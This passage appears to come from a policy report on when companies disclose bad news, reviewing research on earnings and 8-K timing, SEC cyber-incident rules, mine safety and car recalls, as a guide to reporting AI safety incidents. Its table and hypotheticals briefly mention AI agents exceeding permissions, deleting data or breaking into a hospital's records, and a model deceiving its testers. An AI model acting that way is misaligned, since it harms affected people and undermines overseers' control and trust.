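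Companies change their announcement times so often that an occasional tactical choice is hard to spot. In any given year, 82% changed the weekday at least once. Most of these changes probably had innocent causes, such as a director's travel plans, and the researchers couldn't observe managers' intentions.

A fixed routine can also create a false pattern. If a company always reports at 4:30 p.m., both its good and bad news come out after hours. Doyle and Magilke (2009) therefore looked only at companies that had switched their reporting times. On average, these companies were no more likely to report bad earnings after trading than before the market opened. Earnings announcements during trading have also become rare. *Around-the-Clock Media Coverage and the Timing of Earnings Announcements* found that 27% came out during trading, down from 67% in earlier research. By 2011 the share was 2.2%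 in deHaan and colleagues' data, so reporting earnings outside trading hours now reveals very little.

Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) make the most damaging criticism of the Friday effect in *Are Friday announcements special?*. They studied announcements of earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share sales. For all five, the market appeared to react less on Fridays. They then separated companies that had announced something on at least one Friday from those that never had. The Friday group also drew weaker reactions from Monday to Thursday (Vedrashko 2016, a summary with the same title). Within that group, reactions on Fridays were no weaker than on other days.

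A small example shows how this can mislead. Company A's shares move 4% on news and company B's move 8%, whatever the day. A makes 50 announcements on Fridays and 50 on other days, while B makes 100, all on other days. The average move is 4% for Friday announcements and (50 × 4% + 100 × 8%)/150 = 6.7% for the others. The average Friday reaction is therefore 40% smaller, although neither company's shares react differently on Fridays.

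DellaVigna and Pollet acknowledged that they couldn't fully control for differences between companies, though their results held after they adjusted for several of these differences, including company size. Michaely and colleagues' method is more convincing because it compares companies with themselves. The question isn't fully settled, though. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, report that after the correction, the American effect disappears for every type of announcement except earnings. They found no sign of Friday inattention in Australia, where companies must disclose important news continuously. The continuous disclosure rule may explain this, but Australian companies and investors differ from American ones in other ways.

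Friday evening may be a special case. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), Michaely and colleagues found that companies announced their worst earnings then, and that insiders afterwards traded in the direction of the news. They considered Friday evening the only time slot with robust evidence of opportunism. According to the abstract for an earlier seminar by Michaely at the Tinbergen Institute, the market responded to Friday-evening earnings just as it did to the same companies' earnings on other evenings.

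### Unscheduled news on Form 8-K

Earnings releases are a poor model for AI incidents because companies usually announce their dates in advance. *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?* (Segal and Segal, 2016) covers 167,470 non-earnings 8-Ks that 5,685 listed companies filed from 2005 to 2013. It excludes companies that never varied their filing times. Its main measure of bad news was the balance of positive and negative words in each filing, but this balance explained very little of the change in share prices.

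They therefore also looked at events that are bad almost by definition, including delisting notices, terminated contracts and accounts that investors should no longer rely on. The table compares the whole sample with about 6,900 filings that reported only one such event.

| Time of filing | All 8-Ks in the sample | 8-Ks reporting inherently bad events |
|---|---|---|
| After trading hours | 51% | 62% |
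| Last trading day of the week | 21% | 26% |
| After hours on the last trading day | 10% | 16% |

Segal and Segal found that, after adjusting for company size and other factors, the odds of an after-hours filing were about 50% higher for inherently bad events. When they defined bad news as any filing followed by a negative abnormal return, the odds were only 3% higher.

Segal and Segal tested whether companies file after hours to give investors the night to digest important news. They compared the good news that moved prices most, by 9% on average, with the bad news that moved them least, by 0.4%. Companies were still more likely to file the minor bad news after hours.

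The link between bad news and timing was stronger for voluntary items than for compulsory ones, which have a deadline of four business days, so having a choice seemed to matter. A company would normally report an AI incident under Item 8.01, "Other Events", which has no deadline. Item 8.01 was the most common item in the sample, appearing in 30% of filings.

Companies that filed 8-Ks but had no shares in the market database showed little sign of this behavior, which suggests that pressure from a visible share price is part of the cause. These companies were probably also smaller, although Segal and Segal found no difference between small and large companies among those with listed shares.

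The tactic didn't work. Share prices fell just as much when companies filed bad news in the evening as when they filed it during the day. Segal and Segal suggest that managers still believe timing helps because they never find out what would have happened if they had chosen another time. Marina Niessner, however, found in her working paper *Strategic Disclosure Timing and Insider Trading* (2015) that companies released negative 8-K news when investors were distracted, that prices then underreacted, and that insiders took advantage.

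Companies can also draw attention away from bad news by bundling it, or releasing it together with good news. In Segal and Segal's sample, some 8-Ks contained both compulsory and voluntary news. When the compulsory news was bad, listed companies added good voluntary news 48% of the time, compared with 44% for companies without listed shares.

*How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* (2022) studied good news that companies released separately on the same day as bad news. Its sample was 49,652 non-earnings 8-Ks that came with a press release, filed between 2005 and 2018 according to the University of Notre Dame's *Companies hide negative news by issuing unrelated press releases alongside SEC filings*. Companies with negative filings were 7% more likely to release positive, unrelated news at the same time. According to a summary by the American Accounting Association, share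 prices then reflected the bad news more slowly, and companies did this more before insiders sold shares and when disclosure was mandatory. The sample excludes companies that filed bad news without a press release, which might be the least noticeable way to disclose it.

A 7% difference is too small to show what any one company intended. AI developers also make so many announcements that some incident reports will inevitably coincide with good news. If a developer publishes good news on three of the five working days in a week, an incident report released on a random working day has a 60% chance of falling on one of those three days.

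### Executives who are about to sell shares

Executives may time bad news to benefit themselves rather than the company. Aboody and Kasznik (2000) studied executives who received stock options on a fixed schedule. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a set price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so the holder gains if the share price is low that day. In a sample of 70 earnings forecasts, executives due to receive options just before an earnings announcement were more likely to issue pessimistic forecasts than those who received them afterwards. The sample is small and covers only forecasts.

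Daines, McQueen and Schonlau later found the same pattern in companies' 8-Ks, which tended to lower share prices before scheduled option grants and raise them afterwards (described in Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018, *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*). An upcoming grant can therefore lead a company to release bad news earlier.

Chief executives who are about to sell shares have the opposite incentive. Edmans and colleagues studied the months in which chief executives' shares and options vested, meaning that the executives could now sell the shares or exercise the options. Boards had set these months years earlier, so they couldn't have chosen them to fit current news. Chief executives sold some of their holdings in 57% of the months in which shares vested. Compared with the average month, companies released 0.57 more items of news whose timing they controlled,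 such as product announcements, in months when vesting made a sale likely. This was a 20% increase, and they released less news in the months before and after.

All the extra news was positive. Each item raised the share price by about 0.4% over 16 days and 0.25% over 31 days. The median chief executive who sold did so five days after the news. A 0.4% gain on the average $5.26 million that vested in a year is worth about $21,000. Edmans and colleagues found no change in the amount of negative news, so their study is evidence that executives move good news toward a sale, but not that they hide bad news before it.

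Two weaker sources also point in that direction. Meng's (2022) doctoral dissertation concluded that chief executives withhold bad news from mandatory disclosures before selling shares. *Insider Trading and Strategic Disclosure* (2020) found unusually large amounts of good news on days when executives sold shares under prearranged plans, and found that prices fell afterward. However, sales under these plans may depend on the share price, so good news could have triggered some of them.

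These motives could be stronger at a newly listed AI developer, where many employees own shares they have never been able to sell on the open market. Underwriters usually bar insiders from selling for up to 180 days after an initial public offering, so a developer that lists in November might have thousands of employees waiting until May to sell. An engineer selling $2 million of shares in May would receive $160,000 less if the developer announced an incident in April, rather than June, and the share price fell by 8%. The engineers who investigate the incident may also be waiting to sell.

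The law limits what employees can gain from silence, because anyone who knows of a material undisclosed incident is barred from selling shares. The company can stop all employees from selling while it investigates, but an unexplained ban would alert them that something was wrong. It may be simpler to disclose the incident before the date when employees can sell. Nobody has tested which of these pressures is stronger, and the vesting studies cover chief executives rather than staff.

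The newest relevant study, *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* (2026), examines members of Congress, who must report their share trades but may do so electronically or on paper. It found that the trades reported on paper were more profitable, which suggests that members with better information chose paper more often. It attributes this pattern to weak rules and lax enforcement. Companies are subject to different rules, but letting them choose the format of an incident report could invite the same behavior.

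### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that companies tend to release unscheduled bad news after trading hours. This pattern holds under several definitions of bad news and when each company is compared with itself. Managers have a plausible reason to do this, since attention is lower in the evening. The evidence that they gain by it is much weaker, because Segal and Segal found no benefit in the share price.

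The evidence that investors ignore Friday news depends on the method, and it mostly disappears when researchers compare the same companies across weekdays. It is more likely that companies delay bad news, since tests based on price reactions, earnings reports and short interest all suggest that they do. But none of these tests measures how many days companies wait, and each could miss incidents that never become public. The effect of lawsuits on disclosure varies with the type of suit and with whether a company fears one or has just been through one.

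Even the stronger patterns are averages over thousands of filings, so they can't be used to infer the motive behind a single announcement. About 10.4% of all the 8-Ks in Segal and Segal's sample came out after hours on the last trading day of the week. If a developer published ten incident reports at times that followed the same distribution, the chance that at least one came out in that window would be two in three, and the chance that four or more did would be about 1.5%.

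## What cyber-attack disclosure shows about deadlines and materiality

Cyber-attacks resemble AI safety incidents more closely than cancelled contracts or weak earnings do. Both are technical events that a company may not discover for months, their extent is often unclear at first, and they embarrass the people whose job was to prevent them. Lawmakers have also tried several kinds of disclosure rule for cyber-attacks, so there is a record of how companies behaved under each. The comparison may understate the temptation to stay silent about AI, because a hacked company can present itself as the victim of a crime, while a developer whose agent deletes a customer's records has to admit that its own product did it.

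### What companies disclosed when they had a choice

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later uncovered. In the month the news came out, share prices fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones. They concluded that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones.

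They also estimated that companies disclose an attack only once investors see about a 40% chance that one has happened. Such suspicion lowers the share price before any announcement. If an attack would reduce a company's value by 5% and investors think it 40% likely, the shares already trade about 2% lower, so disclosing the attack lowers them by only about another 3%. Investors would rarely become that suspicious about an AI near miss, because it leaves few traces outside the company.

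Severity may explain only part of the gap between 0.7% and 3.6%. Investors may also have penalized companies for hiding the attack, and outsiders are more likely to uncover large attacks than small ones. The comparison also leaves out attacks that nobody uncovered.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that when companies withheld a cyber-attack, there was significant insider trading before the news came out. Managers were less likely to trade before disclosure when state law clearly required them to report the attack than when the decision depended more on their own judgment. A clear reporting requirement may therefore reduce insider trading as well as the number of attacks companies withhold.

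Companies that do announce an attack can still choose the day. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, measured how much other news competed for attention when companies announced data breaches. They estimated a median loss in market value of $347 million on a day with an average amount of competing news, and $85 million when competing news was one standard deviation above average. Segal and Segal, by contrast, found that filing bad news in the evening did not help companies' share prices. One possible reason for the difference is that journalists can cover an evening filing the next morning, but may never return to a breach they passed over for a bigger story.

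INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, describes the timing as intentional. The price estimates show what a company could gain by choosing when to disclose, but they can't establish intent, because losses would be smaller on busy days even if companies chose their days at random. Foerderer argued in an announcement from his university (TUM, 2022) that longer deadlines make this kind of planning easier.

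A rough calculation supports this argument. Suppose one day in six is busy enough with other news to shrink the loss in this way, and that busy days occur independently. A company with five business days to choose from would have a 60% chance of at least one busy day, and a company with twenty would have a 97% chance. Companies can't predict most big stories, but they know the dates of elections and major trials in advance.

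### Laws that require notice to the people affected

California passed the first state law on breach notification in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws require a company to notify people when someone obtains certain personal data about them, such as Social Security numbers, without authorization. The duty to notify depends on whether the data was exposed, so a company can't avoid it by deciding that the breach is too small to affect its profits. California originally required notice "without unreasonable delay". Since January 2026 it has also required notice within 30 days of discovery, with exceptions for police investigations and for work to determine the scope of the breach.

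Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) tested whether state laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches reduced identity theft. States adopted the laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in consumers' identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission between states with and without a law, from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. People who know of a breach can freeze their credit or watch their accounts, and companies may spend more on security to avoid having to send embarrassing letters.

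The effect is modest, and the data are imperfect because many victims never report identity theft. A breach notice may also prompt some people to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored, which would hide part of the benefit. Still, this is better evidence that disclosure protects outsiders than the share-price studies offer, and it comes from laws that require firms to notify the people at risk. If an AI agent exposes patients' records, a filing aimed at shareholders may not reach the patients.

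### How the SEC's four-day deadline works

Until 2023, no SEC disclosure item dealt specifically with cyber-attacks. Guidance in 2011 and 2018 reminded companies that the general items on risk factors, legal proceedings and known trends might cover them. According to the SEC (2023), companies gave very different amounts of detail about the cause, scope and impact of attacks. The SEC's 2023 rule added Item 1.05, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", to Form 8-K, and most companies had to comply from December 18, 2023.

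A company must disclose a cyber-attack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, not of discovering it. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The SEC had proposed a stricter standard, "as soon as reasonably practicable", but dropped it after commenters objected that companies might rush to conclusions on too little information.

Suppose a company discovers an attack on Monday, March 2, 2026. If it decides on March 4 that the attack is material, its report is due on March 10. If it decides on March 20, the report is due on March 26. If it decides the attack is immaterial, no report is due. California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical AI safety incident runs from discovery, so it would fall on March 17 in all three cases.

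The SEC expected some companies to stall, and gave examples of unreasonable delay:

- A board committee is responsible for the decision, and the company puts off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather the members.
- The company extends its internal deadlines for assessing how severe an incident is, to support a later decision.
- The company changes the criteria for telling senior managers about an incident.

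A company that knows enough to decide whether an attack is material can't delay that decision because its investigation is unfinished. For example, a company that has lost a large quantity of especially important data may be able to conclude that the attack is material before it knows the attack's full extent. But the SEC also said that following normal internal practices is enough to show good faith. A company that wrote a slow procedure before it had any incidents is therefore in a stronger position than one that slows down a fast procedure after an incident.

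The filing must describe the material aspects of the attack's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or likely impact on the company. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. If it doesn't yet have some of the required information, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out. The SEC dropped proposed requirements to state whether the attack was continuing, whether data had been compromised and how far repairs had progressed.

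The SEC considered and rejected two simpler rules. A fixed financial threshold would have missed attacks that mainly damage a company's reputation. Reporting attacks only in quarterly and annual reports would have made the delay depend on when in the reporting period an attack happened.

A company can postpone the filing on security grounds only if the U.S. Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days and can be extended by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a national security risk can justify a final extension of up to 60 days, for a maximum of 120 days in total. Any further delay requires an exemption from the SEC.

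AT&T used this exception in 2024. It learned on April 19 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records, and the Justice Department approved delays in May and June. On July 12, twelve weeks after the first warning, AT&T reported that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers.

The rule's penalties for not disclosing are weak. The SEC can bring a case, but failing to file under Item 1.05 does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5, and a company that files late keeps its right to use a faster form for later share sales.

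### What companies have filed

*Lessons Learned* (2025), by Debevoise, a law firm that tracks these filings, provides the best early count. By the end of 2024, 26 companies had filed under Item 1.05. Only seven reported a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so in an amendment. Many early filers said the attack had not materially affected their finances, even though Item 1.05 is reserved for material incidents.

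On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC division that reviews company filings, discouraged this practice. He asked companies to report an attack under a different item, such as Item 8.01, which has no deadline, if the attack was immaterial or they hadn't yet decided whether it was material. The table shows Debevoise's counts before and after Gerding's statement, followed by totals from its May 2026 update, as reported by Compliance Hub (2026), a website about regulatory compliance.

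| Period | Companies using Item 1.05 | Companies using Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rule to May 21, 2024 | 17 | 6 (from January 2024) |
| May 21 to the end of 2024 | 9 | 28 |
| Total by May 2026 | 29 | 50 |

The statement seems to have changed where companies reported attacks more than how many they reported. About four and a half companies a month disclosed an attack under either item before the statement, and about the same number did afterwards (three companies used both items and are counted once). Item 1.05 filings became more informative. Two of the 17 companies that used the item before the statement named a material impact in their first filing, compared with five of the nine that used it afterwards.

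The statement also made the compulsory Item 1.05 easier to avoid. A company can announce an attack under Item 8.01, continue its assessment and never decide that the attack was material, which would start the four-day deadline. Compliance Hub reports that only a few of the 50 companies that used Item 8.01 later filed under Item 1.05. Most of the attacks may have been immaterial. Companies also have a legitimate reason to file early and voluntarily, because doing so protects them against the accusation that they hid the attack.

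If the two Debevoise counts use the same method, only three more companies filed under Item 1.05 between the end of 2024 and May 2026. There may have been fewer material attacks, or companies may have become more willing to call attacks immaterial. Readers can't tell which from the filings, because a company that decides an attack is immaterial doesn't have to publish its reasoning. The counts also miss some disclosures, since Hunton, another law firm, notes that some companies described attacks only in quarterly or annual reports, or under a third 8-K item meant for Regulation FD.

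Most companies that disclosed attacks under Item 1.05 did so quickly. Debevoise found a median of 4.5 business days between detection and disclosure, and nearly half of the companies filed within four. The mean was 7.88 days because a few took much longer. These figures cover only companies that filed, whether because they decided the attack was serious enough or because they chose to file anyway, so they leave out any company still deliberating after six months. They also count from detection, which can come long after the attackers first get in.

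Opinions differ on how much investors learn from the filings. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) judged that companies reported quickly but gave little more than the minimum detail, and that they filed less often than the threat of attacks would suggest. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that recent filings had more detail about affected systems and stolen data, especially under Item 1.05. These findings can both be true because the early filings contained so little detail. According to Debevoise, 20 of the 26 companies reported that attackers had accessed or taken data, but only six described that data or the attackers' target in the first filing, and nine more did so in amendments.

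Pressure from SEC staff produced some of the extra detail. The staff sent 14 comment letters about Item 1.05 filings between late May and late July 2024. One went to AT&T, which had filed under Item 1.05 but said it had not determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. The staff asked how many customers the theft affected, how long the hackers had access and what methods they used. They also rejected AT&T's view that an attack could be material without having a material impact to describe.

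This exchange shows a problem that AI developers would also face. A theft of nearly every customer's call records is plainly serious for the customers, but its effect on a company of AT&T's size may be small or slow to appear. When a disclosure item is about the impact on the company, managers have little to say in it about the people whose data the hackers took.

### Enforcement from Yahoo to SolarWinds

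In April 2018, Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million in the SEC's first penalty for failing to disclose a cyber-attack. Yahoo's security staff learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, and they told senior managers and lawyers within days. For almost two years, Yahoo warned in its filings only that breaches might happen, the same kind of hypothetical risk factor that later caused trouble for Google's parent over Google+. Yahoo disclosed the theft in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. Its shares fell about 3% the next day, a loss of nearly $1.3 billion, and after Yahoo revealed a second breach, Verizon cut the purchase price by $350 million.

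In October 2024, four technology companies settled similar charges without admitting or denying them. All four were victims of an attack in which Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. The penalties were $4 million for Unisys, $1 million for Avaya, $995,000 for Check Point and $990,000 for Mimecast. Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data. Avaya had told investors that the hackers read a limited number of emails, but not that they had accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

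Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two commissioners who had voted against the 2023 rule, dissented from these settlements. Debevoise reports that they objected to the SEC's aggressive approach and questioned whether Item 1.05 disclosures were effective. They had a fair point about incentives. If the SEC punishes companies for leaving out details that seem important only in hindsight, lawyers will tell clients to include every detail they have, and investors will struggle to find the ones that matter.

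A December 2024 settlement with Flagstar, a bank, is more useful for designing a reporting procedure. Flagstar paid $3.5 million over misleading statements about a 2021 attack. The SEC found that the people responsible for disclosure had received regular updates on the attack. But the bank's procedures gave no guidance on what makes an incident material, who should decide, or how to record the decision. An AI developer could have the same problem if its safety engineers and securities lawyers each assume the other group will make the judgment.

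In its most ambitious case, the SEC sued SolarWinds itself and the company's head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about poor security before and after the Orion attack. In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims. He found that SolarWinds's risk factors had warned investors adequately, and that the SEC relied on hindsight in challenging the 8-K the company filed within days of learning about the hack. He also rejected the theory that weak cybersecurity breached the legal duty to maintain internal accounting controls, which exist to keep financial records accurate.

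The surviving fraud claims concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website, in which the company assured customers that it had strong password and access controls. The SEC alleged that employees knew this was untrue. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped these claims too, so no court decided whether they were correct. But in the 2024 ruling, the court had treated a web page written for customers as a possible source of securities fraud, and an AI developer's safety page could create the same exposure.

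According to Compliance Hub, as of May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate filing under Item 1.05. Compliance Hub expected one in 2026 or 2027, but the end of the SolarWinds case makes that less likely. Nobody yet knows how long a delay the SEC will consider unreasonable.

### The campaign to repeal the rule

On May 22, 2025, five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, according to LexBlog. They argued that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the government, which is meant to let officials help victims and warn other targets without alerting the attackers. Banks must already notify their regulators of serious computer incidents within 36 hours.

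Criminals can also use the rule as leverage. In November 2023, the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have hacked, had not reported the attack. Item 1.05 wasn't yet in force, but the complaint showed how an attacker could put more pressure on a victim to pay. An outsider who caused an AI system to misbehave could similarly threaten to report the company to the SEC.

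The SEC had answered some of these arguments when it adopted the rule. It accepted that news of an attack might alert other attackers, but thought investors' need for timely information justified the remaining risk, particularly since companies can leave out technical details. Sharing information with officials or other companies doesn't in itself trigger a filing, so a company can warn the government on the first day, before it has judged whether the attack is material.

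Confidential reporting is also less complete than the petition implies. A 2022 federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. But the duty begins only when the agency issues its final rule, which was still awaiting White House review on November 10, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Investors won't see the reports even after the duty takes effect. The 3.6% fall for withheld attacks also suggests that other disclosure rules left many serious attacks hidden, which weakens the stronger argument for repeal, that companies would have to disclose the worst attacks under those rules anyway.

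Item 1.05 was still in force in early December 2026, although the SEC has become less favorable to cyber disclosure in general. In 2025 it withdrew proposed cybersecurity rules for investment advisers and funds, CyberScoop reported. Its review of Regulation S-K could affect Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Mondaq describes a suggestion to simplify Item 106 so that it doesn't shame companies into changing their practices. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a November proposal, would amend several parts of Regulation S-K but not Item 106.

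### Whether an AI model's intrusion is a cybersecurity incident

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence on or conducted through a company's information systems that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. These include systems the company uses but doesn't own. The SEC says an accident can also count as unauthorized, so an incident doesn't require a malicious attacker.

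Suppose an agent running on a developer's servers breaks into a hospital's patient records without anyone's permission. The intrusion went through the developer's systems but endangered the hospital's information, so it is probably not a cybersecurity incident of the developer. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the definition refers to "a registrant's" systems, which could mean those of any company that files with the SEC. That reading is strained, since the definition of information systems refers to "the registrant" and Item 1.05 requires disclosure of the impact on the company making the report.

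The table applies the definition to several kinds of AI incident. Each answer is an interpretation of the rule's text, because neither the SEC nor a court has ruled on such a case.

| Event | The developer's incident? | Another company's incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions and deletes data on the developer's servers | Probably | No |
| An agent on the developer's servers breaks into another company's system | Probably not | Yes |
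| An agent that a bank runs on its own systems deletes customers' accounts | Probably not | Probably the bank's |
| An agent damages a cloud system that the developer rents for testing | Probably | Possibly the cloud company's |
| Thieves copy the weights of the developer's model | Yes | No |
| A model deceives the staff who test it, without affecting systems or data | No | No |

The definition only partly overlaps with California's AI safety law. California doesn't require a developer to report stolen weights if nobody is hurt, but Item 1.05 would require a filing if the theft was material to the developer. A model deceiving its developer can be a critical safety incident in California, yet it may not endanger any information system.

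The break-in at the hospital could require a public filing from the victim but not from the company that built the agent. If the hospital belongs to a listed company worth $2 billion, a $100 million loss is 5% of its value and probably material. The same loss is 0.01% of the value of a trillion-dollar developer. Private companies and government agencies, like the owners of some websites on which Claude models took unintended actions in 2026, don't file 8-Ks. If the victim is one of these, Item 1.05 would probably not require a report from anyone.

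## Evidence from mines, product recalls, aircraft and automated vehicles

The SEC's rule on cyber-attacks mainly concerns their effect on the company reporting them. Failures of mines, cars, drugs and aircraft mostly hurt workers, customers and bystanders, as a dangerous AI system would. Regulators of these industries have kept safety records for decades, so researchers can sometimes check whether the way safety problems become public affects how many people get hurt.

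### Mine safety records in SEC filings

Twenty-nine miners died in April 2010 when West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine exploded. Inspectors had cited the mine for safety violations more than 600 times in the previous year and a half, according to State of the Planet (2016), a Columbia University blog. In response, a West Virginia senator added a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law Congress was drafting at the time.

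Section 1503 requires SEC-registered companies that operate mines to list specified safety violations, orders and citations in their periodic reports, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure*. Some enforcement actions also require a Form 8-K within four days, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. One is an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues to get miners out of a place where they could be killed or badly hurt at any moment. The company must report the order even if it is immaterial to its finances.

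The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) already published these records on its website, so Section 1503 gave investors almost no new facts. This let researchers isolate the effect of repeating the information in financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the registered companies' mines, relative to the others, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. The safety improvement came with a 0.9% fall in labor productivity.

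The comparison matters because mines may have been getting safer anyway. If injuries fell from 100 to 92 at mines outside the rule and from 100 to 80 at mines under it, the estimated effect would be a 13% reduction (1 − 80/92), not 20%.

Christensen and colleagues think the rule worked by making investors more aware of safety. They call SEC filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community", whereas few investors look at MSHA's website or find its data easy to use. Mutual funds' ownership of a company fell more than twice as much when it disclosed an imminent danger order on an 8-K as when the order appeared only on the website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points more negative when an 8-K also reported it. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average loss around an 8-K reporting an imminent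 danger order at 0.39% of the company's value.

Managers may also have paid more attention to safety, because an order that once stayed with the manager of a mine now has to reach the company's securities lawyers within days. Some of the fall in injuries could instead reflect underreporting, since mine operators report their own injuries, but citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount. Other listed owners may also have improved safety in response to the Upper Big Branch disaster itself rather than the disclosure requirement, since that mine's owner was a listed company.

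Hans Christensen, the study's lead author, doesn't favor extending the approach. Writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022), he argued that registered companies may give up their riskiest mines to private or foreign owners, who wouldn't have to disclose anything to the SEC and may be no safer. He also doubts that the SEC is equipped to enforce social policy. Karen Woody, a securities law scholar, raises a similar objection in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* and adds that such rules stretch materiality "to a breaking point". The study covered 151 registered owners, but miners at other companies face the same dangers. AI has an equivalent gap because OpenAI is still private.

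Ownership by a listed company may make a mine more dangerous. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) covers 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed between private and listed owners. After a listed company bought a mine, or the mine's owner went public, violations involving low-probability accidents rose by nearly 57%. Deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average, though this estimate is probably imprecise because deaths are rare. Coal output per hour of work rose by 13.2%. Violations rose mainly at the mines with the largest productivity gains, and only in years when coal prices were falling and managers were under pressure to show results.

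This is compatible with Christensen's finding, because disclosure could reduce a danger that listing had increased. Gilje and Wittry measured the effect of a mine changing to a listed owner, while Christensen and colleagues measured the effect of requiring listed owners to disclose more. Gilje and Wittry also found that when MSHA's inspectors moved farther away, mines with listed owners committed more violations but privately owned mines did not, which suggests that investors are a poor substitute for inspectors.

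The mining result applies only partly to AI. Investors in mines reacted to standard records from government inspectors, which let them compare one mine with another. No inspectorate monitors AI developers in this way, and California keeps its incident reports confidential. Copying a safety record into a 10-K could change a developer's behavior only if someone had first compiled a reliable record.

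### Car recalls that follow a competitor's

Mine owners have a fixed time to report an inspector's order. A car maker has more control over when it reports, because it usually decides for itself whether a fault is a safety defect. American rules require it to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of that decision. The SEC's deadline for reporting cyber-attacks also runs from the company's own decision.

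In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball, Wowak and colleagues (2022) analyzed 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013. They used a statistical model in which each recall can temporarily raise the chance of others, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The model placed 73% of recalls in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with 7.6 recalls following the first.

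Companies have a financial reason to avoid being the first to announce a recall. The study reports that the share-price penalty for a leading recall was up to 67% larger than for a following one, but the average returns differ by even more. From the day before the announcement to five days after it, abnormal returns averaged −0.89% for leaders and −0.22% for followers. The 67% may come from the gap between these figures, which is 0.67 percentage points. For a car maker worth $30 billion, about the average in the sample, that gap amounts to $200 million. But when the researchers extended the window to 30 days after the announcement, neither loss was distinguishable from zero.

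A simplified version of their model shows why a company might wait. Suppose a recall would cost shareholders $270 million if the company went first and $70 million if it followed a competitor, and there is a 25% chance that a competitor will announce one next month. Waiting a month saves an expected 0.25 × $200 million = $50 million. A company that cares only about its own losses will wait if leaving the faulty part on the road for another month costs it less than $50 million. Once a competitor announces a recall, the company should follow immediately, because the savings from following shrink with time.

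Acharya and colleagues' model, in which bad news about the market prompts companies to speak, also predicts clusters. Companies in that model speak to correct investors' suspicions, whereas the car makers here announce recalls close to other companies' recalls to draw less attention to their own.

Clusters could also arise when several car makers buy the same faulty part from a shared supplier, but this probably explains only a minority of them. In about 30% of clusters (81 of 266), at least one follower recalled the same type of component as the leader. Chance is harder to rule out, because at the average rate over the 48 years, about six recalls would fall in any 34-day period, not many fewer than in a typical cluster. The study's model controls for differences between companies and between quarters, but the clusters are less striking than the 73% figure suggests.

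The researchers also couldn't tell when each company learned of its defect. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) reports that Kaitlin Wowak, one of the researchers, recommends that NHTSA collect this date, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drugs and medical devices. A company would find it harder to wait for a competitor to go first if its report had to show the delay.

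An AI developer has the same reason to let a competitor report first, and possibly a stronger one. There are so few frontier developers that the first to admit a new kind of failure will get most of the attention. The small number also makes this behavior hard to detect. If two developers report similar incidents in the same week, the second might have waited for the first so that its own report would draw less attention, or it might have found its incident only because the first report prompted it to search its logs.

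### Drug warnings on Fridays

Doctors and patients may be less likely to notice announcements made on a Friday, even if investors notice them as readily as any others. In *The Friday Effect*, Diestre, Barber and Santaló (2020) studied the FDA's drug safety alerts, which warn about newly discovered side effects. Friday alerts were shared 34% less on social media and appeared in 23% to 66% fewer news articles than alerts on other days.

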